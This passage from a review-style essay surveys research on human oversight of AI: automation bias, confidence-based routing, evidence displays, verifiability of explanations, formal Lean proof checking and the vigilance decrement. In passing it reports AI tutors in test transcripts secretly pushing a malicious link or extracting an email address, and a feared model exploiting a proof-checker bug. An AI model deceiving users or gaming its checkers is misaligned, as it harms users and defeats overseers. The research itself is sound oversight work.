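Physicians did sometimes defer to the AI, and they did so more often when they thought a cited source supported its answer. In 48 decisions, a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which answers looked well supported, so those answers may also have been more plausible in themselves. Still, these physicians had the training to read a source critically, and they often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

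Experts also sometimes reject correct advice. Physicians who were wrong at first kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the AI was right. According to Medical Economics, a trade publication, highly trained experts are the most likely to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. This may help explain why physicians working with a language model did not reliably beat the model alone in the trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026).

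Training in the use of AI is another possible safeguard. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because only half the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average gap. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than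 no advice.

Long experience seems to help more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, so the readers had reason to trust the system by the time it failed.

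Some evidence suggests that experts show less automation bias in their own work than in experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in seven studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Most of the studies that found a clear bias had used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The survey suggests that those workers had no incentive to check carefully, but when Recchia and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, confidence in wrong answers still rose. The experts' familiarity with the task may therefore matter more than their motivation.

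Evidence from routine medical work is encouraging but indirect. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, specialists' notes were similar whether or not they had received a chatbot's assessment. This suggests that the specialists did not copy the assessment, but the comparison did not measure whether they caught its mistakes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians edited notes drafted by a model, one of which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six removed the false entry, and the one who missed it was the least experienced. This was only one error, and a physician could presumably check it against the patient's record. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to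 verify, so the same physicians might do worse with a false claim that they could not check against the record.

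## What should an assistant show a rater?

The physicians who consulted a language model became more accurate, but they would have done better still if they had copied its answers. This pattern is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled experiments that each compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

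Researchers usually report the size of such gaps as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, give the 2024 figures for human-AI combinations as 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against the better of the person or the AI alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

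The losses came mainly from tasks where the AI was better than people. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes another experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. It also describes an experiment on identifying birds in pictures, in which people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Malone's explanation is that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, scalable oversight is at a disadvantage, because the overseer is usually less capable than the AI. Rating is also a kind of decision, and combinations of people and AI did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

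Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* repeats the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, and uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. As of October 2026, it covered 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Results were better where people and AI divided the work. This is a correlation across very different experiments, so whether dividing the work helps still needs to be tested.

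### Letting the AI decide what it is sure of

Jain and colleagues tested one way to divide rating between AI and people, called confidence-based hybridization, in which the AI rates the items where it has high confidence and people rate the rest. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to users. Three specially trained checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

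The AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and taking their most common rating for each sentence raised this to 80.6%.

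People then took over the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The accuracy of such a hybrid is

H = A + s(h − a)

where A is the AI's accuracy on everything, s is the share of items that go to people, and h and a are the accuracy of people and of the AI on those items. Here s is 280/1,918, or 14.6%. On these sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3% of the time, so

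87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they still improved the result because their ratings were used only for the 280 low-confidence sentences. By the same figures, the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and people on about 82%. Both were less accurate on the low-confidence sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and people's by only 11.

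The formula also shows the limit of routing, since even raters who made no mistakes on the 280 sentences would have brought the hybrid only to 93.5%. The AI made about 236 errors, and no person saw roughly 125 of them because its confidence on those sentences was high. The method therefore doesn't help an overseer who mainly fears confident mistakes. The gain also disappears once the AI matches people on the items where its confidence is lowest. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably made it look a little larger.

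### Evidence without a verdict

The AI can also assist the people who receive the low-confidence sentences. It is less accurate on those sentences than they are, but its searches might be useful even when its conclusion is wrong, so Jain and colleagues tested the parts of its output separately. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people, one of which worked unaided. Eight groups saw different selections from the AI's search results, the quotations it had picked as evidence, its reasoning, its judgments and its confidence. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a minimal form of debate in which neither side responds to the other.

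For a sentence about the vitamin C in strawberries, the evidence might be two quotations, one giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg and the other giving the content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g. The rater then has to combine the two figures, whereas the fuller displays already combined them and added the word "Accurate".

The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

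| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Only search results with evidence significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than they would have done alone. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing a judgment with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. A judgment on its own lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, though not significantly.

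Search results alone and the two opposing outputs made no significant difference in either case, and raters may have ignored them. The opposing outputs were twice as long as any other display. Raters took longer with every kind of assistance than without it.

Raters over-relied on the AI despite repeated warnings that its output could be misleading. They still did so in a follow-up where they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The offer raised unaided raters' accuracy on sentences the AI had misjudged from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same offer.

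People seem to value evidence but look at it less when something easier is also on the screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked claims with an AI's help. They rated the underlying evidence as the most useful information they had, but used it less often when the AI also gave an explanation.

To measure what evidence added to the hybrid, Jain and colleagues ran another round with the evidence display and collected enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which gives

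87.7% + 0.146 × (84.5% − 60.5%) = 91.2%

The published figure is 91.3%, and the difference is due to rounding. Evidence probably does not account for all of this increase. The new round was open to people who had taken part before, so many of these raters had more practice than the ones who scored 71.3%. In the comparison between groups, evidence raised individual accuracy by 6 points and majority-vote accuracy by 13.

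### What changed with practice

By the third wave of experiments, individual raters working unaided were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 hard ones, up from 67.3%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, judgments and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display without the confidence score did not significantly lower accuracy.

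With practised raters and majority votes, the hybrid reached 90.3% without assistance, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest display. Even with the fullest display, the hybrid did better than the AI alone, but a developer would have been paying for an assistant that made the raters worse.

One plausible reason is that deferring to the AI lowers a skilled rater's accuracy more. The AI was right on 60.5% of the hard sentences, so copying it would have lowered a typical new rater's accuracy by about 7 points and a practised rater's by almost 14. Another is that evidence saves raters some searching, which helps less once they have learned to search well. Jain and colleagues did not test either explanation, and some of the improvement may have come from better raters being more likely to return. Whatever the cause, an assistant that does well in a trial with new raters can be useless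 or harmful a few months later.

### The same method on harder questions

Checking short factual sentences suits people with a search engine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to 1,886 questions from nine sources, including some about long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI they used was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and 420 people recruited online answered the questions without its help.

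The researchers dropped one source of questions on which the AI was almost perfect and used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing thresholds. On the 952 questions left for testing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the answer chosen by the majority of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, from chance.

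A router choosing between the AI's answers and people's could not have improved much on the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a router that picked the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI was right and people wrong on roughly 28% of questions. When only one of them was right, the odds were therefore about 3 to 1 that it was the AI, so a router needed strong evidence to overrule the AI, as a rater does.

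Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each:

| Accuracy on 122 low-confidence questions | Unaided | With the top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

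The AI alone was right on 37.7% of these questions, so people with its help did only slightly better. Their improvement on the questions the AI got wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to fix on the first answer even when it was wrong and the second was correct, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. The over-reliance was milder than in the fact-checking study, where the fuller displays made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. But these participants had little accuracy to lose, since without help they were right on fewer than one in five of the questions the AI got wrong.

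In the second kind of assistance, the AI split a question into subtasks, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the AI combined the results. This helped on questions that needed several separate web searches, raising the majority's accuracy from 45% to 55%, although there were only 20 such questions. On long stories, the majority's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, the same as the AI's own score, but people contributed almost nothing because the AI was confident about nearly every subtask.

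The method got all 17 deception transcripts wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving a gardening lesson was secretly trying to make a user click a malicious link. The assistant divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, and none of them concerned whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Why routing worked in one study and hardly at all in the other

One of the nine sources consisted of factual questions that required a web search, much like the task Jain and colleagues used. Routing gained 1.6 points there, the same as in their study. That gain is only three questions out of 180, but it suggests that the difference comes more from the tasks than from the routing rules.

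A low confidence score shows that an item is hard for the AI. Routing the item to a person helps only if the person does better on it than the AI, so h − a in the formula has to be positive. In the fact-checking study, h − a was about 11 points. On the low-confidence questions of Xu and colleagues, the majority vote of people scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%, so sending all of those questions to people would have lowered the total. When an AI is unsure about a sentence because its search turned up poor sources, a person may find better ones. But an online rater will usually also fail on a chemistry problem that the AI can't solve.

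Routing also needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help identify which answers to check. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

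In the fact-checking study, accuracy rose with confidence. But on the deception transcripts, all 39 versions of the confidence score that Xu and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Recalibrating the scores could not help, because it changes the numbers without adding information about which answers are wrong.

This is unfortunate, because people had the most to add in detecting deception. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor sometimes had a hidden aim. People judged 83.3% of these transcripts correctly and the AI judge 81.7%, and their mistakes hardly overlapped. People noticed when the tutor was coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the AI judge was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing these cases by the type of threat, which would not depend on the AI judge's confidence.

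### When help removes the corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues looked for tasks with more room for improvement. They chose 3,957 items relevant to AI safety, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying, and kept only datasets on which both people and models made plenty of mistakes. Groups of three unaided raters, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so perfect routing, which would use the groups' answer on exactly those items and Sonnet's on the rest, would have reached 78.0%.

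People also complemented a model better than a second model did. On the test items, perfect routing between people and either Sonnet or Google's Gemini would have reached at least 78.1%. Perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached only 74.9%, because they shared more mistakes. Developers who replace a human rater with a second AI judge may lose corrections that neither model would make.

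In practice, routing achieved almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points below those of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Their assistants made matters worse on the items that count most for oversight. One showed raters the model's three most likely answers with reasons, and the other divided the item into subtasks:

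| Raters' accuracy when the model was wrong | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the models were right, assisted raters did better than unaided ones, by 7.3 points with suggested answers and 11.5 points with subtasks. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of each gap.

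The assistant made raters more accurate overall but less useful as a check on Gemini. Raters with subtasks were right on 64.5% of items, compared with 62.5% for unaided raters. But the share of all items on which people were right and Gemini was wrong was about 8% with subtasks, compared with 13.2% without them. That share is the most that any routing rule can add to Gemini's own accuracy.

The researchers had tried to discourage deference by showing the suggested answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence, but this was not enough when the answer the model ranked highest was wrong and another on the list was right. Among raters who picked a listed answer in those cases, only 11% chose the right one on a test of detecting lies, and 16% on a test about emotions in conversation. Raters did not know which answer the model ranked highest, so they can't have been following its ranking.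 The wrong answer may have seemed right to them for the same reasons the model ranked it highest, or it may have come with a more convincing explanation.

Which kind of error increases also matters for safety. Unaided groups correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 81.2% for groups with suggested answers and 84.9% for groups with subtasks. Groups with either assistant were more accurate on safe plans but missed a larger share of the unsafe ones.

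Quotations without a verdict had worked best for fact-checking, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested that display. Shi and colleagues consider it a promising place to start. The equivalent is less clear when no web page settles the question, as with a transcript that may contain deception. Xu and colleagues propose showing the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. This would keep the rater's attention on the deception, but the AI would choose the highlights, and a rater could easily assume that unmarked passages are safe.

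## When does an explanation help someone catch an error?

New raters in the fact-checking study did best with quotations and no verdict, perhaps because they could use the quotations to test the sentence themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. By that standard, even a clear and honest account of the AI's reasoning is useless if it doesn't help the person check the answer.

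### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI states whether a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only "yes" has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route. Fok and Weld compare this difference between checking and finding a route to the hardest problems in NP, which can take exponentially long to solve.

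A check like this can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose a person can always tell when the AI is right, accepts its answer in those cases and otherwise works alone. Together they are right with probability

q + (1 − q)h

where q is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model was right 75% of the time and people alone 55%, so perfect checking would have given about 89% (if people did equally well on the questions the model got wrong). They reached 71%.

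After small changes to the maze question, a drawn route may no longer let the reader check the answer. A route that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route is wrong, but not that the maze has no solution. If there are three exits and the question is which one has the shortest route, a line to the recommended exit isn't enough, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest routes to all three would help, but the reader would still have to trust that each line was the shortest route to its exit.

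Highlighting part of a text as evidence can help a reader check some answers but not others. If an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, it might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can check the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI is asked whether a film review is positive, it might answer "yes" and highlight praise for the special effects in the opening lines, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. As with the beer reviews, the reader can't tell from the highlighted words whether the answer is right.

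The highlighting in the film review may be faithful, meaning it correctly shows what led the AI to its answer. Fok and Weld argue that this matters little for a single decision, since a route drawn after the fact is just as easy to check. Seeing the AI's real reasons occasionally exposes a blunder, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But an AI often goes wrong for plausible reasons. An answer based on a bad reason may also be right, so a reader who spots the flaw still has to solve the problem.

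To support the rule, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and people working with the AI did no better than the more accurate of the two alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the combination did better than either alone. In the other three, which include two of the tasks used by Bansal and colleagues, the combination also did better, but it did so even without explanations. The pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. A stronger test would change how hard the AI's answer is to check while keeping the rest of the task the same.

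### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did this with mazes. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile when

p × d × B > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal it, B is the value of catching the error and c is the cost of checking. This would explain why explanations so often make no difference. Reading an AI's explanation of a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation hardly lowers c.

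Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to find which of four exits from a maze could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers had expected a benefit on medium mazes as well, so their account does not predict how hard a task has to be before an explanation helps.

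Another 170 people received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people with no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the line, but following them took more work.

In an exploratory follow-up, the line changed colour where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is tiny, and the result depends on software that can already tell where the route goes wrong, so the person only has to notice the colour. Software that could mark the false step in a legal argument this way would remove most of the difficulty of oversight.

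When 114 people worked on the largest mazes, they also over-relied less if a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent. Bonuses did not eliminate over-reliance in the studies by Recchia and colleagues or Jain and colleagues. One possible reason is that a bonus raises B but has little effect when d is low. Someone who checks carefully can see a line crossing a maze wall but may still miss a mistranslated word of Lojban.

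### Reading a source or reading an explanation

Checking a fact usually means consulting a source, which takes time. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks of reading a model's explanation instead. The claims came from a game in which players try to write statements that fool other players. The model, GPT-3.5, judged about 78% of them correctly when it could draw on passages from Wikipedia.

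Eighty crowdworkers, split into five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. One group had no help. The other four saw ten Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5's explanation, both, or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table divides the claims by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation reached the right verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
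|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people with an explanation did worse than chance, and they spent about as long on those claims as on the others. A developer who looked only at the overall results would miss this and choose the explanation. Overall, people were right 74% of the time with an explanation and 73% with passages, and they took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. People who had both took slightly longer than people with passages alone and were not significantly more accurate.

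Showing readers explanations both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but readers then had to choose between two confident accounts. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. The supporting explanation repeated that he was third, the opposing one put him fifth, and neither included anything to show which was right.

Readers who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave those same places for his death and burial. Readers can catch this kind of error without a source, but it is probably one of the first that better models will stop making.

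### Measuring whether a justification helps

A developer who wants models to produce checkable answers needs a way to score them. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, propose one. A reader first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the model's justification, meaning the reasoning or explanation that comes with it. This sorts the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the reader judged it correctly. The measure, called balanced verifiability, then averages how often readers who see the justification are correct in each cell:

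V = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Here are the cells, with the results for two models on grade-school arithmetic problems:

| Cell | Answer | Verdict without the justification | Llama 3.1 (8B) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Wrong | Accepted, a mistake | 0.595 | 0.073 |
| v₂ | Wrong | Rejected, correctly | 0.764 | 0.263 |
| v₃ | Right | Rejected, a mistake | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| v₄ | Right | Accepted, correctly | 0.963 | 0.991 |
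| V | | | 0.804 | 0.569 |

A reader who accepts everything scores 0 in both wrong-answer cells and 1 in both right-answer cells, for an average of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Unlike an ordinary accuracy test, the balanced measure therefore doesn't reward readers for deferring to a good model. Splitting the answers by the reader's first verdict also avoids giving a justification full credit for answers that were easy to judge without it.

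The readers behind these figures were AI models. To see whether they could stand in for people, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. They were correct 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one, a gap of about four judgments out of 152 in each condition, so the justifications had no clear effect. Agreement between the AI raters and the students had a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but AI raters could still be fooled in many cases where students would not be, or the reverse.

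Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 96% of the arithmetic problems and Llama on 78%, yet raters caught far more of Llama's errors. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which was right on 90% of a set of competition problems and had the highest verifiability of the seven.

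One explanation is that strong models justify their wrong answers better, but the few questions they get wrong may also be harder to judge. The low figure of 0.263 for DeepSeek-V3, which covers wrong answers that raters first rejected but mostly accepted after seeing the justification, may also reflect the study's setup. Zhu and colleagues let the AI raters reason before their first verdict but not before their second, because this matched the students best. Some raters may therefore have changed their minds because they were no longer working through the problem themselves.

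The same uncertainty affects the results on training. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through direct preference optimization, a relative of RLHF that trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In one of them, Tulu, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 66% to 82%, while v₁ fell from 0.717 to 0.602 and v₂ from 0.872 to 0.824. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers more fluent and so harder to spot. But it also corrected many of Tulu's errors, and those that remained may have been the subtler ones. On competition problems, both wrong-answer scores fell too, but V rose slightly because right answers became easier to confirm.

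### Clearer writing and new information

Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or with the repetition removed, which might expose errors if fluency was hiding them. All three styles lowered V on arithmetic for every model they tried. Adding hedges to the answers the model was least sure of did not help much either, because its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. A more readable explanation did help with the highlighted mazes, but there the wall was already visible on the page, whereas tidying a justification does not show the reader which step is false.

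Two methods that added information did work. For mathematics, the rewriting model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised V by 0.024 to 0.083. Comparing attempts did not reliably help with factual questions, so for those Zhu and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each claim and mark the doubtful ones. This raised V by 0.026 to 0.086. An overseer of the most capable model available has no stronger model to use, and comparing attempts will not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

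### When software checks every step

Software can check an AI's mathematical proof without being better at mathematics than the AI. A formal proof gives enough detail for a program to check every step against the rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean is a language for writing such proofs. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

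On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The German site KIberblick noted that nobody yet understood it (*Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, 2026).

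They could certify it because the remaining questions were much smaller than the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed those questions nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Only the first needs human judgment, and people had already confirmed it. The statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that produced it, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted it to suit the proof.

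Software handled the other three. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. One took about 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Fluent writing has no effect on this kind of checker, so a model cannot use it to hide a gap in the proof.

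A model might still exploit a bug in the checker. Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI became good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people worried a model asked for a proof might use one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen a model try this without being asked to, but had written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

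A person still has to check the statement, where it is easy to make a mistake. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because no one can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone excluded zero but typed n = 4 in place of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a correct proof of the n = 4 case alone, which Fermat himself had proved.

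The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short because Mathlib already contains the definitions it needs. Other statements are much longer. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. To confirm what Axiom's system proved, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. Sometimes the code does not state the main theorem at all. This was true of about 38 of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI had not said that the code stated those theorems.

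Much of what raters judge has no formal statement to check. A developer can prove that the hospital program meets a written specification, but the proof will not reveal a fault that the specification doesn't cover. To check a factual answer, readers need a source they trust. Whether a defendant will miss a court date depends partly on events that nobody can foresee, so Fok and Weld expect verification to help less there, however good the explanation. A lawyer can check the citations in a contract, and a doctor can check the doses in a treatment plan, but they need judgment to decide whether the contract is wise or the plan suits the patient. People may not even agree on what would count as a correct answer to some questions of ethics or taste.

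## Can people stay alert for rare failures?

When no software can check a model's outputs, a person has to read them, and if the model is good, the reviewer may read hundreds of sound answers before finding a faulty one. Psychologists began studying this kind of work during the Second World War, when British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched.

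### Long watches and rare targets

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the resulting test, published in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a blank white surface, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in 100 was a signal they had to report.

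Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, at least half of the decline came within the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance fully. Participants who were telephoned after an hour and told to try harder improved sharply. But in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat the call as a useful interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Warning participants to expect more signals at a certain time did not help either, nor did telling Skitka's flight students to verify.

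People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. This prevalence effect occurs even when people have plenty of time to look. Mackworth's signals vanished in a moment, but a radiologist can study a scan for as long as necessary, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may arise because players had seen the rarest items too seldom to know them well.

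A rater reading answers at their own pace is in much the same position as the radiologist. Someone watching an AI agent work in real time is closer to Mackworth's participants, because they can miss the moment to intervene.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

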